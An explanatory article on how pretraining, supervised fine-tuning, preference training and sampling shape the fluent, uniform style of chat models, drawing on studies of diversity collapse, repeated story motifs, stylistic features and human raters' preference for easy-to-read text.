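# Why language models write fluent, polished text: how training and alignment shape their style

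## What polished text is and how a chat model is trained

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out requests. Their answers share a style that many readers now recognise, with clean grammar, orderly paragraphs or lists, and an even, assured tone. This style tends to stay the same even when the content is poor. It comes from training, which has several stages, each with different data and a different measure of success.

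Suppose someone types "Why do onions make you cry?" (both replies that follow are invented for illustration). A base model, which has had only the first stage of training, might carry on like this:

> Why does garlic make your breath smell? Why do carrots turn your skin orange? Answers on page 14. Filed under Kitchen Science, 3 comments

A chat model might write:

> Onions make you cry because cutting them releases an irritating gas, and your eyes produce tears to wash it away. You can reduce the effect by:
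> - **chilling the onion** before you cut it
> - **using a sharp knife**, which crushes fewer cells

The first text is good English. It continues the kind of page where such a question might appear, down to the comment count. *What Broke & Why* (2026) similarly explains that a base model given a question about the capital of Italy produces more questions because, in the training data, one quiz question usually comes before others. The second text addresses the person who asked, puts the answer first, stays on the subject and stops. It also gives unrequested advice in a list with bold type, and expresses no doubt.

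Real models behave much like this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave two models the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, named George W. Bush, then continued with text about John McCain, a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both responses contain the right name, so in this case the further training visibly changed how the model presented the answer.

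### Five components of polish

Polish covers grammatical fluency, readability, coherence, tidy formatting and confident delivery. These terms need fixed definitions because researchers evaluating generated text have used the same words for different things. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues reviewed 165 papers with human evaluations. They found 204 named dimensions of quality and reduced them to 71 distinct criteria, according to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022). Some definitions also mix these qualities. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) includes a description of fluency that refers to sentences being easy to understand, and a description of readability that refers to the rate of grammatical errors.

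*Grammatical fluency*, in the narrow sense, means that sentences follow the rules of the language. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) uses this sense in its instructions to raters, and adds that simple English is as valid as complex English. *Readability* is how easily the intended reader understands the text, which is close to the definition in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021). A sentence can have either quality without the other. "The report the committee the minister appointed wrote disappeared" is grammatical, but most people have to read it twice. "Me lose key, you look in car?" breaks several rules but is easy to understand.

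*Coherence* is a property of the whole text and means that its sentences follow one line of thought. The sentences in "Lisbon lies on the Tagus. Fish in the Tagus need oxygen. Oxygen has eight protons." are each fluent and easy to read, but together they are incoherent. *Formatting* is visible structure, such as headings, lists, bold type and line breaks. It doesn't guarantee that the ideas are structured, since a list of three reasons can give one reason in three wordings. *Confident delivery* means stating things without signs of doubt, whether or not they are true. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is confident but false, while the hesitant "I think it may be Canberra" is right.

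Researchers often measure style features, which are narrower than these components. A style feature is a countable property of a text's surface, such as the length of an answer, the number of lists in it or how often a phrase recurs. Counting these features is easier than judging readability, but the counts are only a proxy for it, since more lists may make a text clearer or more tiresome.

### Pretraining

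A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$p_\theta(w_1 w_2 \cdots w_n) = p_\theta(w_1)\; p_\theta(w_2 \mid w_1)\; p_\theta(w_3 \mid w_1 w_2) \cdots p_\theta(w_n \mid w_1 \cdots w_{n-1})$$

Here $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the text's $n$ tokens in order, the upright bar means "given", and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training raises the probability the model gives to the tokens that actually came next. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, call the negative logarithm of a token's probability its surprise. A token given a probability of one half has a surprise of about 0.7, and a token given a probability of one in a hundred has a surprise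 of about 4.6. Pretraining lowers the average surprise over an enormous body of text. To write, the program draws a token from the probabilities, appends it and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less probable tokens.

For most commercial models, nobody outside the company knows what text the model was trained on. But for Olmo 3, another family from the Allen Institute, the developers released the data and the intermediate versions of the models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. A "midtraining" stage followed, with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen particular skills, and then a stage with 50 or 100 billion more for handling long documents.

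At this stage, the model learns to predict the next token of existing documents, whether an encyclopedist or an angry commenter wrote them, and no one judges the model's own prose. Developers' judgments about quality affect the model only through their choice of documents. The Olmo developers gave extra weight to text rated higher in quality, and they included instruction data in midtraining to prepare the model for the training that follows. A modern base model may therefore already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, which makes it harder to treat its output as a sample of how people write.

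### Supervised fine-tuning

All training after the base model is called post-training. It can be short. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, the base model took about 47 days to train and post-training took about nine.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. As Lambert explains, training minimises the same quantity as before, the surprise at the next token, but counts only the answer's tokens. Special markers show where the user's turn ends, where the assistant's begins and where the answer ends. By imitating examples in this format, the model learns to reply and then stop.

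A base model learns the format quickly. In a training exercise that accompanies Lambert's book, a one-billion-parameter base model is trained on No Robots, a small collection of human-written examples. At first it rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the markers. After a few hundred steps it answers the same prompts concisely and ends its answers properly.

SFT, too, compares the model's predictions with example text, token by token, and nobody grades what the model writes. The judgement about good prose was made earlier, when someone wrote or approved the example. The source of the examples has changed over the years. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, used on the order of 10,000 examples, primarily from human writers. Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly written by other models, including GPT-4o.

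### Preference training

An example shows one good answer, while preference data contain two answers to the same prompt and record which one a rater preferred. The preference applies to the whole answer, and in their simplest form the data don't show whether the rater liked the facts, the warmth or the bullet points.

In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use these records to train a reward model, which is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, the most common assumption in the field according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025):

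$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ for the prompt $x$. The rewards of the two answers are $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number $z$ into a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if $A$'s reward is one point higher and 88 per cent if it is two points higher. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so a reward is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

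Lambert regards this as a useful approximation of human preference that often works well. It is still a severe compression, because one number has to represent all five components of polish as well as accuracy and usefulness.

The chat model then writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pursuing the score without limit would be risky, because the reward model only approximates what raters like. The usual objective therefore contains a brake:

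$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

In this formula $x$ is a prompt from the collection $D$, and $y$ is an answer that the model writes to it. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model in training, or more exactly for the probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$ that it gives to possible answers, with the dot in $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ meaning all of those answers together. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, over prompts on the outside and over the model's answers on the inside, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old:

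$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the new model more often gives answers that the old one rarely gave. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this difference is penalised, and the whole second term is called the KL penalty.

An invented case gives a feel for $\beta$. Say the starting model uses a list in 10 per cent of its answers, lists earn half a point more reward, and training could raise their share to 90 per cent while changing nothing else. The average reward would rise by 0.4. The divergence would be about 1.76, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the move costs 0.18 and pays, and at $\beta = 0.5$ it costs 0.88 and does not. (The objective also has an exact solution, which matters for how a slight preference hardens into a habit.)

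Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chat model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with each probability measured against the reference model's. Its formula follows from the Bradley-Terry model and the objective above, though *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats the two methods as equivalent only under certain conditions.

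Despite the phrase "human feedback", the judges can be people or models. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) note in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* that the open datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 use human raters, while UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 collection use GPT-4-class models as judges. In RLHF, the reward model scores the answers during reinforcement learning, even when people made the original comparisons.

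To show the effect of this stage, Lambert asked two versions of Tülu 3 70B what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. The SFT version wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. The DPO version gave similar information in a longer answer, with five numbered points under bold labels, a list of applications, a list of challenges and a closing paragraph, even though the developers had used a variant of DPO that controls for length. One prompt is little evidence of average behavior, but the example does isolate this stage, since both versions start from the same base model. Because a model judged the Tülu 3 pairs, the extra structure reflects the model's judgments at least as directly as any human taste.

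### Checkable rewards

A program can check the results of some tasks without relying on opinion, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running tests on a piece of code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with such a program. The model attempts a task, the program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Tülu 3 used roughly 10,000 prompts for this. RLVR for later reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, has used far more computation.

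In its pure form, nothing grades the prose, so a clumsy solution gets the same reward as an elegant one. But developers often mix the forms. The last round of training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. Ettinger and colleagues included tasks without a checkable answer in the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3 Think.

The order of the stages isn't fixed either. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes Apertus 1.5 8B, an open model that went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage, in that order, and RL-Zero, a version of Olmo 3 that received reinforcement learning without SFT. Several developers in 2026 first train separate specialist models, then use them all to teach a single model; Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3. The makers of ChatGPT and Claude have not published their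 full training methods, so evidence about how each stage affects style comes mostly from open and often small models.

Developers deliberately shape style. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) lists style, along with helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, among the behaviours that preference training can instil, and the Olmo developers adjusted the lengths of their preference data to get concise answers. But some stylistic habits may be unintended. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that the growing use of one contrastive phrase in scientific papers is a side effect of pairwise comparison. Which parts of a chat model's style did developers ask for, which did they foresee and accept, and which arose without anyone noticing?

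## What models learn by imitation: pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

The base model that answered the onion question with more questions was already writing correct English. Pretraining lowers a model's average surprise at the next token, and grammar helps a great deal with that prediction, even though the formula has no term for it. After "The keys to the old cabinet", for example, most writers continue with "are" or "were", even though the nearest noun is singular. A model that predicts the verb from the subject of the sentence has lower surprise here than one that predicts it only from the word "cabinet". Almost every sentence in the training data contains some dependency of this kind.

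Errors are harder to predict than correct forms because people make them in different ways. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 90 out of 100 writers spell "definitely" correctly and the other ten are split evenly among five misspellings. A model that matches these proportions gives the correct spelling a probability of 0.9 and each misspelling 0.02. The model can still produce errors, and a base model will tend to misspell words when it continues a comment thread full of misspellings.

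A model trained on many people's writing also ends up with a style somewhere near the middle of theirs. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which Zamaraeva and colleagues compared texts written by people and by language models. The people used more varied grammar than the models but a less varied vocabulary, and they differed from one another more than any of them differed from a model.

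Learning by imitation requires enough text in the language. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the opening of an existing English or Czech text to continue. Llama 3.1 405B Base continued English very convincingly but produced nothing usable in Czech. The researchers found no base model that worked properly in Czech; most repeated fragments or drifted into English. They cite an estimate that English made up 93 per cent of the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and that every language other than English, French and German made up less than 1 per cent.

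### Filters for "quality"

Developers filter web text before training on it. They remove duplicates and junk, and many also run a classifier, a small program that scores each page by its resemblance to a sample of text they consider good. For GPT-3, that sample consisted of Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. In 2022 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas scored higher. The scores did not correspond to factual reliability or literary prizes, so "quality" here meant something closer to the writing habits of a particular social group.

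Later filters use different samples. In 2024 the DataComp-LM project, a large collaboration on training data, trained its classifier on instruction-and-answer pairs, mostly from GPT-4, and popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. It kept roughly the top tenth of web pages. The filter favored pages that read like helpful explanations, so some of the preference for assistant-like prose entered the data before any fine-tuning. OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, took most of its pretraining text from the resulting collection. The DataComp-LM team chose this filter because models trained on its output did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. It probably affects the models' prose too, but how much is an open question.

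Models may learn formatting in the same way. Freeburg (2026) argues in *The Last Fingerprint* that selecting for well-organised text also selects for Markdown, because sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow use it. Markdown marks headings with hash signs and list items with dashes. Freeburg has no figure for Markdown's share of any training set, so the argument depends on what is known about the sites.

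### Sampling settings

The person or company running a trained model decides how to draw from its probabilities. Temperature, written $T$, changes the probability $p(w)$ of each possible next token $w$ to

$$q_T(w) = \frac{p(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_v p(v)^{1/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. At $T = 1$ nothing changes. Below 1, likely tokens gain at the expense of unlikely ones, and as $T$ approaches 0 the program always takes the most probable token. In the spelling example (treating each spelling as one token), a temperature of 0.5 raises the correct form from 90 per cent to about 99.8 per cent.

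Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, removes the unlikely tokens. The program sorts the tokens by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, and draws only from those. A threshold of 0.9 excludes the five misspellings. These settings make a model's spelling and word choice more regular than the text it learned from, without further training.

They seem to have much less effect on style in a wider sense. Milička and colleagues ran many of their models at temperatures of 0 and 1 and found no systematic difference in the stylistic measures. The two versions of a model usually scored close together, but in some cases the low temperature made the text worse. An older completion version of GPT-3.5 Turbo imitated English style very well at 1 but had the second-worst score of all at 0, and in Czech some models at 0 repeated one sentence or paragraph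 endlessly.

### Fluency that nobody rewarded

If pretraining supplies the grammar, a model should stay fluent through later training that rewards something else, as long as that training doesn't teach it bad habits. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Norwegian Bokmål, the more common of the two written standards of Norwegian. Norwegian has about five million speakers and no instruction dataset written by humans.

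They compared three chat models descended from the base model Mistral Nemo 12B. One was Mistral's own chat version of Nemo. The other two came from NorMistral 11B, a version of Nemo with extra pretraining on Norwegian. For the reinforcement learning model, the researchers trained NorMistral for one pass over 1,000 English conversations to teach it to respond to requests, then had it write eight Norwegian answers to each translated prompt. Mistral's chat model scored the answers on general quality, such as correctness, safety and conciseness, but not on fluency. For the SFT model, they trained NorMistral on Norwegian machine translations of the answers in No Robots, the collection of human-written examples from the previous section.

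Five native speakers then compared answers to 100 prompts, in 300 pairs, for fluency alone. With a tie counting as half a win, the reinforcement learning model won 67.5 per cent of its comparisons with the SFT model and 91.8 per cent of those with Mistral's chat model. The SFT model won 87.5 per cent of its comparisons with Mistral's. The reinforcement learning model therefore wrote much more fluent Norwegian than Mistral's model, its own judge, but this gap is weak evidence about the training method because Mistral's model never had the extra Norwegian pretraining. The comparison between the two NorMistral models is fairer, and the difference there was modest. The annotators found both answers equally fluent in about a third of those pairs.

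Samuel and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with eight different judges and measured the results with an automatic fluency score. The judges' own scores ranged from 39.0 to 84.2, but the models they trained all scored between 92.1 and 94.2, with practically no correlation between the judges' scores and the models' (0.067). The researchers attribute this to the model training only on its own sentences. The judge can make some of those sentences more likely than others, but it never adds any. The automatic scorer is itself a modified NorMistral, so it might favour NorMistral's Norwegian, although it agreed with the human consensus in 85.5 per cent of the clear cases.

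By contrast, translating the 1,000 initial conversations from English into Norwegian lowered the final fluency score from 94.2 to 91.0, even after the same reinforcement learning. The translations contained traces of English phrasing, and the model copied them because SFT teaches a model to imitate the surface features of its examples, including their flaws.

### How fine-tuning fixes one register

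Linguists use the word register for the variety of language that goes with a situation, such as a sermon, a text message or a lab report. A base model can continue text in any of these registers if the prompt makes the register clear. SFT gives it thousands or millions of examples in which a single speaker, the assistant, answers in the same manner after the same markers, so the markers become a reliable cue for that manner. Milička and colleagues saw this effect when they gave models texts to continue. The base models carried on with the text, while the tuned models tended to answer questions in it, summarise it or rate it unless they got an extra instruction to continue.

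The Norwegian model needed only 31 training steps on its 1,000 English conversations to learn the chat format, but those steps also made it more likely to answer Norwegian prompts in English. It lost this tendency within the first 50 steps of reinforcement learning.

Those conversations come from LIMA, a 2023 experiment in which Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training. Human raters found the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases. The team concluded that a model gets almost all its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which format and style to use with people.

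In the same year, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's answers, and crowd workers rated the imitations highly. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models improved little or not at all on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, orderly style without its accuracy, and raters who looked mainly at style could not tell that the accuracy was missing.

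Later results support part of this and limit the rest. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) examined 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, including the Think line, whose SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples with reasoning written out by two stronger models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model solved 56 per cent with a single attempt at each, and the model after SFT solved 92 per cent. A change in style alone would not explain this gain, so imitating a stronger model can transfer real skill when there are enough examples and they show how to do the work. But when given 16 attempts at each problem, the base model answered at least 94 per cent of them correctly at least once. Much of the gain therefore came from reliably solving problems that the base model could already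 solve some of the time, which is close to what Zhou and colleagues had proposed.

Does imitation have to end in a single voice? Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, argue that it doesn't. They measure how often two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. For a distribution $\pi$ over possible answers $a$, this collision probability is

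$$C(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)^2$$

If people split evenly between two answers, it is 0.5. A model that gives one of the answers 80 per cent of the time has a collision probability of 0.68, or 1.36 times the human value. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the human distribution $p$ and the model's distribution $q$ has a limit:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

SFT reduces the divergence on the right when it lowers the surprise at examples drawn from $p$. With enough such examples and a good enough fit, the model has to become about as varied as the people it imitates. In experiments with four small chat models and three large opinion surveys, three of the models started with median collision ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, meaning they repeated themselves too much. Fine-tuning on enough real responses brought all four close to 1. On a collection of human solutions to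 programming tasks, some models started too varied, and fine-tuning moved them towards the human level too.

Survey answers are much simpler than essays, and the proof concerns an ideal amount of data. Still, the result is a reason to look at the examples rather than the method. If an SFT model writes in one voice, a likely reason is that its examples were written in only one or two.

Karouzos and colleagues have evidence for this. For every prompt they drew 16 answers, turned each into a vector $e_i$ that represents its meaning, and averaged the distance between all pairs:

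$$D = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big), \qquad K = 16$$

They compared Think with two other lines from the same base model, Instruct and RL-Zero. Instruct's SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. RL-Zero applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

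| Olmo 3 line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its diversity while imitating two teachers. Instruct lost less in SFT and more in DPO, and both ended at about the same level, so broader examples delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. The comparison is imperfect because the developers built Instruct from the Think SFT model, so part of Instruct's SFT result is a recovery of diversity lost earlier.

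Tuning mostly reduces variety of content. On a story-writing task, the distance in meaning between Think's answers was 0.20, against 0.54 for the base model, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Sixteen stories from the tuned model tell much the same story in different words. The training that made the stories more uniform also made them better, according to a model judge that preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the base model's variety on this task and won only about half of its comparisons.

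### Elias in the lighthouse

Researchers have searched the training data for the origin of one of these repeated stories. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo Think model, using five bare prompts such as "Write a story." Of these stories, 88.3 per cent contained at least one of 11 words. More than half had a lighthouse, nearly half had a keeper, and a quarter had a character called Elias. The other words were the names Mara and Elara and several occupations, including clockmaker, baker and librarian.

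The models had not been trained on many stories like this. "Elias" appears 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories and 2.7 times per million in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. The rates in Olmo's pretraining data are about as low. In the stories in the post-training data, the name appears 52.7 times per million words, which is still far below the rate in the generated stories. Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, of which 3,053, or just under 4 per cent, contained any of the 11 words. The share rose by stage, from 3.0 per cent in the SFT data to 8.0 per cent in the DPO data (counting only the preferred answers) and 10.9 per cent in the data for reinforcement learning.

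*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) overstates this result. It says that Hamilton and Mimno traced the pattern to the 3,053 stories and calls this an end-to-end attribution. But Hamilton and Mimno themselves say that the habit cannot be explained by how common the words are in the data. They also did not test the link directly by removing the 3,053 stories and training again. Their list includes ordinary words such as "mayor" and "conductor", so there must be fewer than 3,053 actual lighthouse stories. The data cover only one of the four models, because the other three developers keep theirs private.

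Hamilton and Mimno suggest, as a guess for later work, that lighthouse stories dominate the output, despite being only 4 per cent of the stories, because they are safe. Many of the other stories involve copyrighted characters or adult content, which alignment may teach a model to avoid. Raters' preference for the familiar, known as typicality bias, could also favour lighthouse stories. The average over all stories may also be the wrong comparison. Requests for fan fiction usually specify the characters, so they teach a model little about what to write when the user specifies nothing. The relevant examples would be answers to vague requests. Lighthouses may appear in far more than 4 per cent of those, but nobody seems to have counted them separately.

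Whatever causes the repetition, it doesn't seem to be particular words. In a study of 20 models and four languages, Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that when they banned the familiar names, the models repeated new ones instead.

### Base and tuned models side by side

These studies concern what a model writes about. Researchers have also compared the grammar and phrasing of base models with those of their tuned versions, and most find that the base models write more like people.

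*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes a study in which Reinhart and colleagues gave six models the beginning of human texts to continue and counted 66 grammatical and rhetorical features in the results. The tuned models used present participial clauses ("*smiling to herself*, she left") two to five times as often as people did, and nominalisations ("the *implementation* of the plan") one and a half to two times as often. GPT-4o and its smaller version used the words "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate. Base Llama models wrote more like people than tuned ones did.

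Milička and colleagues used a related method with 16 models. They gave each model the first 500 words of a text from a corpus of contemporary British English and compared the continuation with what the human author had written next. From counts of 67 features they calculated each text's position on six dimensions that the linguist Douglas Biber had worked out in the 1980s, such as how narrative it is. A single score then summarises how far a model strays:

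$$b_d = \frac{\overline{\Delta v_d}}{\mathrm{SE}_d}, \qquad B = \sqrt{\sum_d b_d^2}$$

Here $\overline{\Delta v_d}$ is the average difference between the human and the generated text on dimension $d$, and $\mathrm{SE}_d$ is the standard error of the differences between the two halves of the human texts. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B had the best score in English. Its text differed from the human text about as much as two halves of the same human text differ from each other. The oldest base model, OpenAI's davinci-002, also did well, particularly on a dimension where nearly all the others failed. Most models wrote denser, more informational and less conversational prose than humans did, and they spelled out references that a human writer would have left to the context.

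The best score in Czech, from Claude 3 Opus, was close to 40, about as bad as the worst scores in English. The scales aren't strictly comparable, because the Czech version has eight dimensions instead of six and the human Czech texts were more consistent. But the researchers also found that some models failed on every dimension in Czech, which never happened in English.

Their comparison of base and tuned models has another weakness, because the tuned models needed a written instruction to continue in the same style for at least five thousand words and the base models got no instruction. Instructions can affect style considerably. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt that ChatGPT was using in late 2023 (the text that an operator places before the conversation), its style moved away from its own previous output and closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. At least some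 of ChatGPT's style at that time therefore came from the instructions rather than from training.

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that alignment training is not the cause of the AI style. Mahapatra measured how often 24 features appeared in 1,000 texts from each of 13 models, then divided each feature's frequency by its frequency in large training corpora. In the four pairs of base and tuned models, the average ratio was higher after tuning for OLMo 1B (from 8.1 to 104.6), Llama 3.2 3B (from 4.0 to 10.9) and Mistral 7B (from 2.9 to 7.0), but lower for Llama 3.1 8B (from 12.4 to 10.6). None of these differences was statistically significant, with p-values of 0.26 and above.

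The numbers don't support so strong a claim. Three of the four averages more than doubled, but the test didn't detect these increases because the 24 features vary so much that their average is hardly stable. In the tuned OLMo model's text, headings were about 2,100 times as frequent as in the corpus, and they account for more than four fifths of the model's average. The corpora are also an imperfect baseline, because all 15 prompts asked for expository essays on subjects like remote work and climate change, and such essays contain more headings and lists than the web as a whole, whoever writes them.

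Mahapatra's data pose a problem for the usual story, however. The *base* version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into", a phrase that many readers take as a sign of a chatbot, more than any other model did, at about 178 times the corpus rate. The type of essay may explain some of this, and the model may also have learned the phrase from chatbot text on the web. Milička and colleagues value davinci-002 because it is one of the last base models from before such text was widespread, and they compare it to steel made before the first atomic tests.

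Tuning removed a habit from the same small Llama model. Freeburg had its base and tuned versions write essays on ten everyday topics and counted em dashes, another supposed mark of AI writing. The base model used four in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, and the tuned model used none in 9,241. Markdown features such as headings and bullet points also fell, from 28 to 5. The samples are tiny. If both versions really used em dashes at the same rate, all four would still appear in the base model's essays about one time in twenty. The zero is better supported, because Freeburg found no em dashes in roughly 40,000 further words from two tuned Llama models.

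Other tuned models differ widely in how often they use em dashes. Given the same plain instruction to write a 1,000-word essay, GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1 and GPT-5.4 used 1.4. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so even GPT-4.1's rate is within the human range. These companies all pretrain on broadly similar web text, and Freeburg infers that post-training determines how many dashes a model uses. That is plausible, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the base versions of these models, and we can't tell from the counts whether the dashes came from the examples the models imitated or from the preferences of the people and models that compared their answers.

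## What human raters prefer when they compare two answers

Many of the preferences behind chat models come from people who repeatedly read a prompt and two answers and choose the better one. They can see each answer's length, layout and tone almost at once, but checking its claims can take a long time. Suppose someone asks how much they can earn before they owe income tax. One answer gives the wrong threshold in three tidy steps, and the other gives the right one in a rambling paragraph. A rater who doesn't know the figure has to look it up, and the record of the choice won't show whether they did.

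The large developers say little about how their raters work, but researchers who recruit people for similar tasks describe the conditions. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, paid people in Britain and the United States one dollar per comparison, which at about 15 dollars an hour allowed four minutes to choose an answer and write a reason. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked 400 people to compare 25 pairs of short scientific texts. Two of the pairs contained a hidden instruction to click a particular button, which 158 people failed to follow. The researchers removed another 18 who had repeatedly answered in less than 40 per cent of the minimum time needed to read the text. Professional raters may be more careful, but they also have many more pairs to compare.

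### Ease of reading as a cue

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easy it feels to take in information. It describes the reader's experience, unlike grammatical fluency, which is a property of the text. People tend to treat this ease as a sign of truth or quality. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. The colour of the text had no bearing on whether a statement was true, but the students judged more statements true when the text was blue or red, which stood out well, than when it was green, yellow or light blue. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations.

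In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) took excerpts from six personal statements for graduate school and replaced every noun, verb and adjective he could with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. In a milder version, he replaced only every third such word. Seventy-one Stanford students each read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence, which together gave a score from −7 to 7. The original excerpts averaged 0.67, the milder versions −0.17 and the full replacements −2.1. Much of the link between long words and low ratings disappeared once Oppenheimer controlled for how difficult the students found the text.

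Replacing words by rule can make an essay clumsy as well as difficult, so Oppenheimer also tried the reverse. He replaced the long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones, and 85 students rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 for the simplified version and 4.26 for the original. The statistics are somewhat weaker than reported, since the paper gives F(2, 70) = 2.46 and a p-value below 0.05 for the personal statements, but that F value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09. Still, all the results point the same way, including those from a further experiment with two translations of Descartes.

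If this carries over to chat models, a rater who can't check the content should favour whichever answer is easier to read, but there is little direct evidence on this. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of one human text and one model text. They judged the human text more readable only about 30 per cent of the time, and they tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. So people can find model prose easier to read, but the result doesn't show that they rate it higher for that reason. Model prose also isn't always easier to read. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), the models' articles scored as more complex and harder to read than the human ones.

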